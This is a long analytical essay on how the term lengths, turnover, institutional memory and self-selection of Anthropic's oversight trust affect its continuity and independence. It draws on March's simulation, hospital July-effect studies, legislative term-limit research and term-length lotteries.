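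Staggering one-year terms does little to guarantee continuity. On a five-member board, each new member joins four sitting members, and the whole board can't be replaced in one day. But all five can still be replaced within a year, and the longest possible wait for a new majority is shorter than when all the terms end together. Only terms that are both staggered and longer than a year guarantee that at least one current member will still be serving a year later.

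Continuity varies most under five-year non-overlapping terms, because nobody can change the board for four years and then a single vote can replace all of it.

Long, staggered terms delay the replacement of directors, which is good if the people trying to take over are wrong and bad if the board is failing. Suppose three of five directors have stopped paying attention to safety, and the shareholders notice. With one-year terms, the shareholders can replace all three at the next annual meeting. With five-year staggered terms, replacing all three may take until the fifth year if one of them has just started. The same delay would protect three conscientious directors from shareholders who wanted less caution.

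On a self-perpetuating body, the members decide on renewals, so a quick change usually means that some members get rid of others. If a simple majority decides, three of five trustees with one-year terms could decline to renew the other two and have a united board within a year. With staggered five-year terms, they might have to wait up to five years, and some of their own terms could end first.

All of these waiting times assume that seats are full and members are safe from dismissal. NLRB members serve five-year terms, and one term ends each year, according to NLRB's *The Board*, so its calendar is the slow one in the table. Yet Trump had a new majority there within a year of taking office. Two seats were already empty in January 2025, before he fired Wilcox. The board then went almost 11 months without a quorum, according to Bloomberg Government's *NLRB Regains Quorum as Senate Confirms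 Trump Labor Slate* (2025), until the Senate confirmed two new members that December, who made up a majority of the three-person board. Unfilled vacancies let the next appointer fill several seats at once, which staggering is supposed to prevent.

A voting rule slowed the new majority more than the schedule of terms did. By tradition, the NLRB overrules its own precedents only with three votes, and the two newcomers had promised to follow this tradition. They therefore had to wait for a third Republican, whom the Senate confirmed in August 2026, as Wiessner (2026) reported in *US Senate confirms Trump nominees for labor board, cementing Republican control*. A five-seat body could similarly require three votes for its most serious decisions, however many members are present, and the rule would work even when seats were empty.

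The power to dismiss members can make staggered terms almost irrelevant. In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld Trump's removal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission and struck down the law that had protected its commissioners from dismissal without cause. As Wiessner noted, a nearly identical law covers the NLRB, and Wilcox's case was still pending that August. Where whoever appoints the members can also dismiss them at will, the only delay in forming a new majority is the time needed to find and seat three people.

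## What does a body lose when many members leave at once?

If all five members of a board leave on the same day, their successors still have the minutes and any staff the board employs. How harmful the turnover is depends on what only the departing members knew. Boards that oversee AI developers are too few and too new for anyone to measure this, so the best evidence comes from teaching hospitals, which replace a large group of trainee doctors every July, and from American state legislatures, where term limits force out experienced members.

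### Where a board keeps what it knows

Research on institutional memory often starts from a 1991 article by James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson. More than 300 later articles have cited it, according to *What have scholars retrieved from Walsh and Ungson (1991)*, a study of how researchers have used it. According to *Technology Is Not Enough*, their scheme holds that an organisation's memory is held in individuals, culture, transformations, structure and ecology. "Transformations" are the routines that turn inputs into outputs, such as the steps from a list of names to an appointment. "Structure" is the division of work into roles, and "ecology" is the physical layout of the workplace. Written records belong on the list too.

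On a small part-time board, most of these hold very little of what the board knows. Five people who meet now and then have no shared workplace and few roles beyond the chair, and a procedure they use once a year is barely a routine. The board's knowledge is therefore mostly held by its members, its records and any staff.

A board can lose the reasons for its past decisions even if it keeps minutes. If Anthropic's trustees rejected a candidate for the company's board for being too close to a large investor, a new set of trustees might appoint the same person three years later without hearing of the objection.

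An overseer also relies on assurances. An executive might tell the trustees in a meeting that the company won't sell a model for a particular use until an outside laboratory has tested it. If nobody wrote that down, the next trustees can't hold the company to it. Even a written assurance can lose some of its meaning if nobody remembers what the trustees conceded in exchange.

Members also get better at reading what the company sends them. A trustee who has read four risk reports may notice that the fifth omits a test or words a threshold differently. New trustees could find these changes by comparing the reports line by line, but only if they thought to do so.

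New members can rebuild lost skill with practice, but they can't recover an unrecorded promise once everyone who remembers it has left. Most research on turnover measures lost skill, so it may understate what a board loses.

### Why some turnover can help

The best-known argument for turnover comes from a computer simulation. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, modelled an organisation of 50 people who are trying to learn 30 facts about the world. Each fact has the value 1 or −1. On each one, a person starts with the right value, the wrong value or no opinion, with equal probability, so the average person is right about 10 of the 30. The organisation also has a "code", meaning its official beliefs, which starts out blank. Nobody can observe the world directly. In each round, two things happen:

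1. Wherever the code has a view and a person disagrees with it, the person adopts the code's view with probability p₁. March calls this the rate of socialisation.
2. The code learns from the people who are right about more facts than it is. If the members of this group who disagree with the code on some fact outnumber those who agree by k, the code changes with probability 1 − (1 − p₂)^k, where p₂ is the rate at which the code learns. With p₂ = 0.5 and a margin of three people, that probability is 87.5%.

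March ran each version 80 times. When membership never changed, the people and the code converged on the same beliefs, some of them false, and learning stopped. The organisation ended up knowing less when people adopted the code quickly. The code improves only by drawing on people who disagree with it, and quick learners give up their correct dissenting beliefs before the code has incorporated them.

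March then gave each person a fixed chance of leaving in every round and filled each empty place with a newcomer who held random beliefs. This always lowered what the average person knew, since newcomers knew less than the people they replaced. Turnover also made the code less accurate if people were slow to adopt it, but if they were quick, a moderate amount of turnover made the code more accurate after 20 rounds. The code already contained most of what the veterans knew, while a newcomer was occasionally right about something the code had wrong.

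Turnover mattered most when the simulated world kept changing. March gave each fact a 2% chance of flipping each round. With a fixed membership, the code's accuracy rose for a while and then decayed to the level of chance, because nobody was left who disagreed with it. With 10% turnover per round, it stayed at a moderate level. AI changes quickly, so the version with changing facts probably best fits a board overseeing an AI developer. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which rebuilds the simulation with more realistic features, also found that low turnover helps.

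March's result supports replacing members a few at a time. With 10% turnover, about five of the 50 people leave in a round, and the chance that all 50 leave in the same round is one in 10^50.

The model's organisation would survive the loss of all its members fairly well, because its code is stored separately from them. Suppose the code is right about 24 facts when everyone leaves, and the newcomers know 10 on average. If they adopt the code's views with a probability of 0.9, they know 22.6 facts on average after one round. With a probability of 0.1, they know only 11.4. Complete turnover therefore does little harm to an organisation that has written down nearly everything and whose newcomers learn it fast. A five-member board has probably written down much less. *Adding interpersonal learning and tacit knowledge to March's exploration-exploitation model* (Calantone, Zhao and Miller, 2006)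 adds knowledge that a code can't transmit and lets people learn directly from each other. If everyone with such knowledge leaves before the newcomers arrive, nobody is left to teach it.

March's model also assumes that the code learns from whoever is right about more facts, but a real board may take years to find out who that is. Newcomers in the model have random beliefs. March noted that turnover would do much less good if recruits already resembled the code, which could easily happen on a board that picks its own successors.

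### What happens in hospitals every July

Doctors in the United States spend three to five years after medical school as residents, treating patients under supervision. At the beginning of July each year, the most senior residents leave, new graduates arrive and the other residents move up a level. Because the date is fixed in advance, the turnover doesn't depend on how well the hospital is doing. This avoids a problem in most research on the subject, which is that bad management may itself cause more people to leave.

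In *Cohort Turnover and Productivity* (2005), Huckman and Barro studied patients at about 700 hospitals a year between 1993 and 2001. They measured how outcomes at teaching hospitals changed from April and May to July and August. Because hospital deaths rise everywhere in winter and fall in summer, they subtracted the change over the same months at hospitals with few or no residents. They also adjusted for differences between patients, such as age and other illnesses. The table shows the increases that remained. "Major" teaching hospitals have at least one resident for every four beds.

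| Hospitals | Extra days per stay | Extra deaths per 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Minor teaching | 0.05 | No significant change |
| Major teaching | 0.11 | 12 |
| Major, third with the fewest residents per bed | 0.09 | 17 |
| Major, middle third | 0.13 | 15 |
| Major, third with the most residents per bed | 0.12 | 5 (not significant) |

For major teaching hospitals as a whole, stays became 1.9% longer and deaths rose by 4.3%. Both effects shrank during the autumn, and by January to March neither measure differed significantly from its spring level. Huckman and Barro estimated that between 1,500 and 2,750 patients a year died sooner than they otherwise would have.

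Deaths barely rose in the hospitals with the most residents per bed, where the largest increase would be expected. Supervision by senior doctors may be the reason. Among major teaching hospitals, deaths rose by less than one per 10,000 in the fifth with the most senior doctors per resident, and by 15 per 10,000 in the others. That difference is significant only at the 10% level, and a hospital with many senior doctors doesn't necessarily have them supervise residents, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

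Later evidence has been less alarming. In 2011, *July Effect*, by Young, Ranji and colleagues, reviewed 39 studies. Only six of the 27 that looked at deaths found an increase, but those six included five of the 11 better-designed studies and only one of the 16 weaker ones. In *Reassessing the July Effect*, Zogg, Metcalfe and colleagues found that 92 of the 113 studies available by the end of 2019 reported no effect. Their pooled odds ratio for deaths was 1.01 (95% interval 0.98 to 1.05), where 1 means no difference. They suggested it might be time to stop running such studies.

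That is slightly too strong. A 4.3% rise in deaths at major teaching hospitals corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.04, which lies inside the pooled interval. The choice of comparison months also matters. Studies that compared the start of the academic year with the whole rest of the year, including winter, gave a pooled ratio of 0.96, which would imply that deaths fall when new doctors start. Studies that compared it with only the last quarter gave 1.03, with an interval from 0.96 to 1.11. The July changeover probably raises deaths by a few per cent or not at all.

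The evidence for delays is stronger than the evidence for deaths. In *July effect in hospitalized cirrhosis patients*, Celdir, Wehby and colleagues (2025) made the same kind of comparison across about 102,000 hospital stays for liver disease between 2016 and 2019. They found no difference in deaths, but stays at teaching hospitals became 3% longer relative to other hospitals, and 19% longer for patients with severe complications. They advised caution because much of the gap came from shorter stays at the other hospitals. *A nationwide retrospective study of the July effect* (2026) found no significant difference in deaths among patients with upper gastrointestinal bleeding, but its interval, from 0.86 to 1.40, is too wide to exclude a substantial effect.

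The July changeover of residents is closer to staggered terms than to a complete turnover, so it doesn't show that a board can replace all its members with little harm. Because programmes last three to five years, only about a fifth to a third of residents leave each summer. The senior doctors and nurses stay, and Zogg and colleagues suggested that their extra vigilance may protect patients. A board that loses all five members also loses its equivalent of those senior doctors.

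Residents also get far more practice than trustees. They treat patients every day and soon see the results, yet the effects that Huckman and Barro measured took about six months to fade. A board that meets a few times a year might need several years to see as many cases, and the results of its decisions may take even longer to appear.

However, Huckman and Barro cite experiments by Argote and colleagues in which turnover did less damage to complex tasks that called for innovation than to simple ones. Overseeing an AI developer is complex, and some of what an experienced trustee knows will be out of date. But changes in the technology don't by themselves make a promise the company made two years ago obsolete.

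### What happened when legislatures lost their veterans

Hospitals show how newcomers perform, but legislatures, unlike hospitals, have opponents who might benefit from the newcomers' inexperience. In the 1990s, many American states limited how long their legislators could serve. *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures* (Niemi and Rulison, 2011) reports that fifteen states still had such limits in 2011. Most set the maximum at eight years, and the others ranged from six to twelve. Because many veterans reached the limit together, some chambers changed very quickly. In Michigan, 60% of lower house members were new in 1998, and 84% of upper house members were new a few years later.

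*The effects of term limits on state legislatures* (Carey, Niemi and colleagues, 2006) reports a 2002 survey of legislators in all 50 states. Term limits had almost no effect on what kinds of people won office, but governors and the bureaucracy gained influence over legislation while majority leaders and committee chairs lost it. Niemi and Rulison drew heavily on a 2007 collection of surveys and case studies edited by Kurtz, Cain and Niemi. In that collection, legislators and informed observers in states with term limits likewise credited governors and civil servants with more influence than those in other states did. Legislatures with term limits also supervised government agencies less, largely because members lacked experience, and lost some of their independence in writing the state budget.

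Inexperienced legislators depended more on lobbyists for information but were also more suspicious of them, and lobbyists lost the veteran members they had cultivated for years. The laws did not become clearly better or worse. In California, bills became broader and more complex, perhaps because legislators relied more on their staff to draft them.

This evidence is weaker than the hospital evidence. Much of it consists of opinions about who has influence, and states did not adopt term limits at random. Most adopted them through a popular vote, which many states don't allow, so states with term limits may already have differed in other ways from states without them.

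A state legislature is also much larger than a board of five. The country's 7,382 state legislators had about 35,000 staff, or nearly five each. But a legislature resembles Anthropic's trust more closely than a hospital does in that its members come and go while overseeing a permanent organisation whose staff know more than they do. When legislators lost experience, the organisations they were supposed to check became more powerful.

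The strictest of these state term limits allows a legislator to serve six years, about twice as long as any sitting trustee had served by October 2026. No such limit forced the earlier trustees out, but the company has the same advantage in experience over the current trustees, whatever made the earlier ones leave.

### When experience stops helping

Members can also stay too long. Huckman and Barro cite a 1980 article by Barry Staw, who argued that in stressful jobs performance first rises with tenure and later falls. Skill grows fastest at the beginning, and after some years people burn out and put in less effort. Huang and Hilary similarly found that companies do better as their directors gain experience, but that the benefit fades after a point.

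Of these cases, a company director's job is the most like a trustee's. Directors work part-time in a small group, oversee executives who know more than they do, and usually have one-year terms. But studies of company boards mostly measure directors' performance by the firm's financial results, while the trust exists partly to resist decisions that would make money. A director who becomes too friendly with the chief executive might do little damage to profits but still be useless as a check on safety.

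The trust is far from having this problem. Independent directors of large American companies have served, on average, more than six times as long as the sitting trustees. Christiano and Cuéllar each left after seven months, probably before they had become most useful. For now, longer service would probably help. March's simulation suggests that the trust could lengthen service without stagnating by keeping some members for years and bringing in others who see things differently.

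### What could replace overlapping members

Good minutes are the easiest substitute for the memory of departed members. Boards often keep minutes short, partly because a court may later read them, so a board that wants to remember its reasons has to record them deliberately. It could also keep a register of the company's assurances, listing the date, the exact words, who gave them, any conditions and whether the company has kept them. Each entry would take a few minutes. Huckman and Barro cite work by Argote and Epple that found no apparent harm from turnover where work was standardised, because new workers could learn from what the old ones had recorded. A register would let new board members learn what the company had promised, but it would help less with judgement, such as knowing when an executive's answer is evasive.

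Departing members could pass on some of that judgement during a handover period. Resident changeovers at hospitals typically take two to three weeks, and new residents may take on full responsibilities from their first day. The effects on patients lasted about six months, so a few weeks is evidently too short to pass on skill. It might be long enough to pass on facts, since five trustees could explain their main decisions and unresolved worries in a few long conversations.

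A more basic difficulty may be that a handover requires a successor, and the trust's seats have stayed empty for about 13 months on average. Departing trustees could instead write a memo or record an interview for their successors. They could do this even after a sudden resignation, if they could still give the trust a few hours.

Former members could also serve as advisers. They wouldn't need access to new confidential information to explain why they rejected a candidate in 2025. But three of the five departed trustees left because of another job, in one case at Anthropic, and those jobs could make it harder for them to advise. An adviser is most useful in the first year or two after leaving, while they still remember the details.

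Permanent staff are the strongest substitute for departing members, because they can maintain the records, brief newcomers and attend every meeting. In the hospital data, the changeover did the least harm where the largest number of senior doctors were available to supervise. Legislatures with term limits hired more experienced staff and set up training programmes for new members. Niemi and Rulison concluded that such measures made up for some, but perhaps not all, of the lost experience.

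Staff can also acquire too much power over the members they serve. Carey, Niemi and Powell found in an earlier book that term limits seemed to shift influence towards governors and possibly towards legislative staff. A secretary who has outlasted three sets of trustees would largely decide which old documents the new ones read. A trust with only one such employee would also depend on that person staying. Two part-time employees who started in different years would be safer, and still cheap for a body that can choose most of the directors of a company as large as Anthropic.

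None of these substitutes has a vote. Someone who remembers a broken promise can warn the new trustees, but the trustees must decide whether to believe the warning and whether the broken promise is worth confronting a company they have just begun to oversee.

### If only the company remembers

A board that loses its experienced members and has no staff or records of its own will ask the company what happened before. The company's answers may be honest and still differ from what the former members remember. For example, an executive who told the trustees that a model would not go on sale before an outside test might remember describing a plan, while the trustees remembered a promise. A trustee who heard the statement and is still on the board can dispute the executive's account, but if none remains, the board will hear only the executive's version.

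In March's simulation, newcomers learn the errors in the organization's code, its set of accepted beliefs, along with everything else. The faster they learn, the sooner they stop noticing those errors. If the company teaches new trustees what they know about its past, it is in effect supplying the code, and the trustees can end up seeing that history much as its executives do, even if no one misleads them.

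This can happen without a complete turnover. When the membership of OpenAI's board changed in November 2023, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss the chief executive stayed, but a single director with that experience can be outvoted or may leave soon afterwards. If Shah resigned from Anthropic's trust, no sitting trustee could say from experience what the company told the trust in the trust's first 21 months.

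Someone at Anthropic already has some of that knowledge. Cuéllar, who now works for the company, was one of only three trustees for most of the first half of 2026. A duty of confidentiality may prevent Cuéllar from telling colleagues what the trustees discussed, but Cuéllar still knows it. Of the three people with first-hand knowledge of the trust's discussions in those months, one is now with Anthropic's management and two are with the trust.

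The directors the trust elected are another source, since they attend the company's board meetings and would remember assurances the executives gave there. But they can't explain the trustees' private reasons, and because the trust can remove them, they may be tempted to give a flattering account of their own role.

It also matters who pays the staff. Fontaine mentioned a trust team when he joined in 2025. People who work for the trust but depend on Anthropic for salaries and promotions could keep excellent records and still hesitate to remind the trustees of something inconvenient to the company. The trust would be better protected if it hired and paid at least one of these people itself and kept its archive where the company could not alter it or cut off access. The trustees could also send a short written summary after any meeting in which an executive made a commitment, and ask for corrections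 within a week. They would then learn of any disagreement about what the executive meant while they could still ask everyone who had been in the room.

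## Do one-year terms take up members' time or weaken their work?

Renewing a trustee's term takes very little time. If five trustees hold one two-hour meeting a year to decide who stays, and each spends an hour beforehand on each colleague's review, the meeting takes ten hours of their combined time and the reviews take twenty. Three-year terms would cut the total from 30 hours a year to about ten, saving each trustee about four hours a year. The reader who raised the problem in 2023 was worried about searches, which take much longer.

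### How much time searches take

Anthropic's board took a year to find the first five trustees, but that doesn't show how many hours went into the search. The table gives an estimate, based on assumptions, of the hours four trustees would spend looking for a fifth.

| Step | Assumption | Hours in total |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing up a list of names | Two trustees, ten hours each | 20 |
| First conversations | Two trustees meet ten candidates, 1.5 hours each time | 30 |
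| Interviews with finalists | Four trustees meet four candidates, 1.5 hours each time | 24 |
| References and conflict-of-interest checks | Two trustees, ten hours each | 20 |
| Consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive | Two trustees, three hours each | 6 |
| Discussion and vote | Four trustees, five one-hour meetings | 20 |
| Total | | 120 |

Trustees who already know whom they want might need only 40 hours. If their favourite candidates keep turning them down, they might need 300.

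The Financial Times reported in 2026 that the trustees meet weekly and see the company's leaders as often as every other week. If the weekly meeting lasts one hour and a session with the leaders lasts two, a trustee spends about two hours a week in meetings, or 100 hours over a 50-week year. Reading and preparation could easily double that. Surveys by the US National Association of Corporate Directors found in the mid-2010s that directors of listed companies spent roughly 250 hours a year on each board. At 200 hours each, five trustees have 1,000 hours a year between them. The next table shows how much of that time searches would take.

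| Who leaves | Openings a year | At 40 hours per search | At 120 hours | At 300 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, every year | 5 | 20% | 60% | 150% |
| Half the members each year | 2.5 | 10% | 30% | 75% |
| As many as left the trust, 2023 to 2026 | 1.6 | 6% | 19% | 48% |
| One member in five each year | 1 | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| As many as leave S&P 500 boards | 0.45 | 2% | 5% | 14% |

If each search takes 120 hours, searching would take up half of the trustees' time only if more than four of the five left every year. At the trust's current turnover, each search would have to take about 300 hours to have the same effect.

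Vacancies create work and leave fewer members to do it. The trust has had an average of only 3.5 members, who would have about 700 hours a year between them. Its searches would then take up 27% of their time at the middle estimate, instead of 19%.

One-year terms explain at most part of this. Three of the five departing trustees resigned before a one-year term could run out. Even if longer terms had kept the other two, Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson, the trust would have saved only about 80 hours a year, or 11% of its time. The trustees also search for company directors, and they have chosen at least four since 2024: Jay Kreps and the three others listed as sitting in October 2026. If those searches take as long as the searches for trustees, they use about another 155 hours a year, whatever the length of a trustee's term.

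The trust's vacancies lasted 13 months on average. Over that time, 120 hours of searching comes to about two hours a week for the whole trust, so the long vacancies don't show that searching overwhelmed its members. Much of the delay may have been waiting for candidates to decide or for employers to approve, or the trustees may have had more urgent things to do.

Staggering the terms changes when the searches happen, not how many there are. Searching for several people at once can save time because the same list of names serves for every seat. If all five trustees left together, one shared list would save about 80 of the 600 hours. The trustees could save more by handing the early steps to someone else. Morley and colleagues note that the trustees can ask Anthropic for resources as well as information, which could presumably include money for a search firm. The trust also has an administrative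 trustee, an institution in Delaware, but its powers are narrow and meant to keep the trust under Delaware law.

### What happened when legislators drew lots for their terms

One-year terms could still affect how hard members work in the hours they have. Models by Robert Barro (1973) and John Ferejohn (1986) predict that shorter terms make politicians work harder, because voters judge them more often. The *Federalist Papers*, the essays written in defence of the US Constitution, had earlier raised the opposite worry, as *Drawing Your Senator from a Jar* (Titiunik, 2015) recounts. They warned that very short terms would leave representatives too little time to become expert and little reason to pursue policies whose benefits come later.

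Comparing countries with short and long terms can't show how term length affects members' work, because those countries differ in many other ways. A few legislatures provide a better comparison, because members elected on the same day drew lots for terms of different lengths.

Argentina's lower house assigned terms by lottery after democracy returned in 1983. All 254 members had won seats at once, and the constitution required half the seats to come up for election every two years. Each party's delegation from each province split its members into two groups without knowing which would get the longer term. A draw in January 1984 then gave one group four years and the other two. *Term Length and Political Performance* (Dal Bó and Rossi, 2008) compared the groups over the next two years, when both were in office.

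Argentine legislators with four-year terms did more than those with two-year terms on all six measures of effort, and the difference was clearly significant on four. According to J-PAL's *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians in Argentina*, a summary by a research centre that promotes randomised studies, members with two-year terms attended 79.8% of floor sessions and 50.8% of committee sessions. Four-year terms raised these figures by 2.5 and 6.3 percentage points. Members with longer terms also put their names to more committee bills, and almost twice as many of the bills they introduced became law. That increase falls to about 45% if bills they only endorsed are also counted. The differences in speeches and bills introduced were less reliable.

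The longer term raised effort by 0.21 standard deviations on an index combining the six measures. If effort follows a bell curve, that would move a member from the middle of the house to about the 58th percentile.

In 2001, after a constitutional reform, Argentina's 71 senators drew lots for terms of two, four or six years. The longer terms raised the index by 0.46 standard deviations, enough to move a senator from the middle to about the 68th percentile. Senators with four- or six-year terms introduced 49% more bills than those with two-year terms, but the differences in attendance and bills passed were not significant.

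Titiunik studied state senates in Arkansas, Texas and Illinois. After these states redraw their districts, every senate seat comes up for election at once, and a draw then decides who serves two years and who serves four. In the table, a missed vote means the senator voted neither yes nor no.

| Senate | Votes missed, two-year terms | Votes missed, four-year terms | Bills introduced, two-year terms | Bills introduced, four-year terms |
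|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, 1993 and 1995 | 4.5% | 2.4% | 50.2 | 50.7 |
| Texas, 2003 | 2.9% | 1.1% | 60.1 | 76.9 |
| Arkansas, 2003 | 3.1% | 3.7% | 20.6 | 30.7 |
| Illinois, 2003–04 | 11.1% | 10.7% | 80.0 | 67.6 |

The differences in missed votes are significant in Texas in both periods, and the difference in bills is significant in Arkansas. The difference in bills in Texas in 2003 is significant only at the 10% level, and nothing in the Illinois row is significant. Shorter terms didn't clearly increase effort in any state. They also didn't bring senators' voting closer to the politics of their districts, as they should have if frequent elections made senators more responsive.

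The Texas senate began work in January 1993 but didn't draw lots for two-year and four-year terms until 25 March, so the two groups' attendance at votes can be compared before and after the draw. Before it, the senators who would get two years missed slightly fewer votes than the others, 2.1% against 2.6%. Afterwards they missed 4.5%, and the senators with four years missed 2.7%.

The American samples are small. Arkansas has 35 senators and Texas 31, and Titiunik calculated that the tests could reliably detect only effects larger than about 0.6 or 0.7 standard deviations. An effect as large as the one in Argentina's lower house could easily go unnoticed in Illinois.

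Titiunik also cautions that the experiments compare members of the same chamber, so they may not show what would happen if everyone's term changed. Suppose a party gives a complicated bill to a senator with a four-year term because a colleague with a two-year term might not be there to finish it. The senator with the longer term will look more productive, but the chamber won't pass more bills. Titiunik looked for signs of strategic behaviour among the senators and found none. The possibility of work being shifted this way still matters for a board that switches to staggered terms by drawing lots, because whoever draws the one-year term could be given less of the work.

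### Would trustees respond in the same way?

Legislators with short terms might do less because they are busy campaigning, or because they don't expect to still be in office when their work produces results. Campaigning has little relevance for the trust. A few colleagues who already see each other every week elect each trustee, and nobody has to raise money to win their votes.

Campaigning doesn't seem to explain the results in Argentina. If it did, the gap between the groups would have grown in the second year, as the election approached, and it would have been wider for members from distant provinces, who had to travel to campaign. Dal Bó and Rossi found no consistent sign of either. In the Senate, members with six-year terms introduced 81% more bills than members with four-year terms, during a period when neither group had an election coming up. In Texas and Arkansas, too, the gaps appeared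 while the legislature was sitting, long before the last months of the campaign.

In *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians*, the published version of the study, Dal Bó and Rossi (2011) favour the other explanation, which they call an investment payback logic. Some work brings its reward only later, so it is worth more to a member who will be there for four years. A bill in the Argentine house took an average of 327 days to pass, not counting drafting time. Members could also make their future work easier by buying a flat near the legislature, closing a law practice or studying a subject that would keep coming up.

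The effect of a longer term depends on the chance of re-election, which was only 25% for these members. If that chance stayed the same and every later term lasted four years, a member who drew two years could expect to serve 3.3 years in all, and one who drew four could expect 5.3. With a 90% chance, the figures would be 38 and 40 years, and the draw would hardly matter. The data fit this reasoning fairly well. The longer term had much less effect, and sometimes none, on attendance and bills passed among members in safer positions on their party's list.

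A trustee could make similar investments by learning how the company tests its models, getting to know its researchers or giving up a consultancy that takes up the same evenings. Suppose the benefits come after two years. With one-year terms, a new trustee must be renewed twice to still be on the board then. The chance of that is 64% if each renewal has an 80% chance, and about 90% if each has a 95% chance. A three-year term removes this uncertainty, but the trustee might still resign for another job.

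One-year terms should therefore do little to reduce trustees' effort if they expect their colleagues to keep them on. So far at least three-quarters seem to have stayed on when their terms ended, which makes a trustee's seat much safer than one in the Argentine house. But one year is shorter than any term in the experiments, and many tasks take longer than that.

Dal Bó and Rossi found no sign in the Senate that term length mattered less to experienced legislators, who might be expected to depend on it less because they had already made their investments. They concluded that some of what legislators learn goes out of date or that new things worth learning keep turning up. Both are true of AI, so a trustee in their fifth year may need assurance of staying on the board almost as much as one in their first.

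However, the evidence doesn't favour long terms without reappointment. *How Do Electoral Incentives Affect Legislator Behavior*, a study of American state legislators, found that those who could no longer seek re-election sponsored fewer bills, did less committee work and missed more votes. They no longer had voters to impress, but they also had little time for their work to produce results, so either could explain the difference. A trustee in the last year of a single five-year term would be in the same position. Renewable terms of about three years would give members time to finish their work and a reason to do it well.

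All these studies measure how much legislators do. Attendance probably matters on a board as well, but trustees have nothing like bills to introduce, and a trustee's most valuable contribution in a year may be one awkward question. The effect also may not appear everywhere. Short terms did no visible harm in Illinois, which Titiunik suggests may be because senators there work nearly full-time and have more staff. Trustees have other jobs, so in that respect they are more like the part-time senators of Texas and Arkansas.

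### What short terms are good for

A busy person can commit to one year more easily than to five. Most trustees have run organisations, and people who do that can seldom say what they will be doing in five years. Trustees also keep their jobs while they serve, so they give up little by accepting a short term. One-year terms may make it harder to recruit full-time regulators, since few people would give up a career for a post that lasts only a year.

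This argument is plausible but limited, because a trustee with a five-year term can resign too. A one-year term mainly changes what a candidate has to promise. Someone who would feel bound by a five-year promise might accept a one-year term and then stay for six years. But the trust may also attract people who intend to stay for only one year. Under the earlier assumptions, finding such a trustee takes 120 hours of the other trustees' time, and the new trustee then contributes about 200 hours.

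Short terms also make it easier to replace a member who has stopped contributing. Removing someone partway through a term usually means making an accusation, and colleagues may put up with years of missed meetings to avoid it. At the end of a term, they can thank the member and elect somebody else. If a member loses interest at a random moment, the average wait until the term ends is six months with one-year terms, 18 months with three-year terms and 30 months with five-year terms. On a board of five, the other four take on that member's fifth of the work in the meantime.

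When a board member's term runs out, no one has to explain much about why the member left. Anthropic said that Bahl and Robinson had "concluded their terms". Nothing suggests that either of them was inactive, but Anthropic could have said the same about a trustee who wanted to leave, one whose colleagues wanted a change, or one who had stopped turning up. This spares people embarrassment, but it also prevents outsiders from telling whether the yearly review has ever removed anyone. A board with longer terms could get some of the same benefit from a rule that a seat becomes vacant after, say, four missed meetings in a row.

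A changing board can also add skills as the technology raises new questions, and few people in 2023 would have predicted the exact mix that Anthropic's appointees brought. When Anthropic announced Richard Fontaine's appointment in 2025, it said AI would reshape international security, among other things. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar brought experience of law and governance at a time when more governments were adopting AI. Anthropic expected Ben Bernanke to contribute to its research on how AI is changing the economy. Kahn reported that Christopher Stubbs had written about keeping research reproducible when AI models give different answers to the same question.

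These appointments required empty seats but not one-year terms. Fontaine and Cuéllar probably took seats that resignations had emptied. With three-year terms, an average of 1.7 of the five terms would end each year, about the same as the 1.6 trustees a year who have left so far. The trust could therefore still change its mix of skills as quickly as it has until now. When a question comes up suddenly, such as how an AI system got out of a test environment, waiting for a term to end is too slow even with one-year terms, and the trustees would do better to hire an adviser for a month.

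## Does choosing their own successors make trustees more independent?

The trustees who oversee Anthropic elect their own successors, so the company cannot appoint anyone to the trust, which would be the most obvious way to control it. But trustees still depend on their colleagues to renew their terms every year. They may also hope to work for the company one day, and they know that stockholders might be able to abolish the trust.

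### Who appoints, renews, removes and abolishes

An oversight body's independence depends on who can appoint its members, renew their terms, remove them early and abolish the body. Different people can hold these powers. The table compares the trust with the board of an ordinary listed company and with the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against European governments.

| Power | Company directors | Judges of the European court | Anthropic's trustees |
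|---|---|---|---|
| Appoint | Shareholders | An assembly of national parliamentarians, from three candidates put forward by the judge's country | The sitting trustees, after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive |
| Renew | Shareholders | Nobody, since terms are not renewable | The other trustees |
| Remove early | Usually shareholders | The other judges, by a two-thirds majority | The trust agreement governs this; Anthropic's announcements don't mention it |
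| Abolish or rewrite | Shareholders and directors together | The member states, by changing the treaty | The trustees and stockholders together, or a large enough supermajority of stockholders |

A company's shareholders hold nearly all of this power over its directors, who are supposed to answer to them. The trustees decide who sits on the trust, but they don't have final authority over whether it continues to exist.

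Trustees' independence matters most when they choose company directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to the S-1, trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. If they want the company to delay a dangerous model, they have to persuade its leaders or elect directors who will insist on it.

### What self-selection prevents, and what it preserves

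If Anthropic's management filled the vacancies, it could pack the trust with allies without dismissing anyone. About 1.6 trustees have left each year, so at that rate management could appoint three allies in less than two years. It would have most reason to do this when a conflict was approaching, which is when the public would most need the trust. Letting trustees choose their own successors prevents both management and investors from packing the trust.

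Letting trustees choose their successors doesn't erase the company's original choice, because Shah, one of the five trustees Anthropic's board picked, has served during every election since. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, said in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that giving five people such decisions is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

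A body that picks its own members also tends to grow more uniform. Suppose three of five trustees usually defer to the company and two are sceptical of it. Whenever someone leaves, the remaining four elect a replacement who agrees with the majority, or toss a coin if they are split two against two. Each departure has a 40% chance of reducing the minority to one. After that, each departure has a 20% chance of removing the last dissenter. On average, the minority falls to one after 2.5 departures and disappears after five more. At the trust's rate of turnover, those 7.5 departures would take a little under five years.

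Once all five trustees agree, they will elect only people who agree with them, so the disagreement never returns. If an outsider filled each seat and was equally likely to choose either kind of person, all five would agree only about 6% of the time. The effect is weaker on real boards than in the model, because trustees change their minds and can't always tell how a candidate will behave. But a majority can eliminate disagreement without plotting to, just by thinking its own judgement is sound and looking for people who share it.

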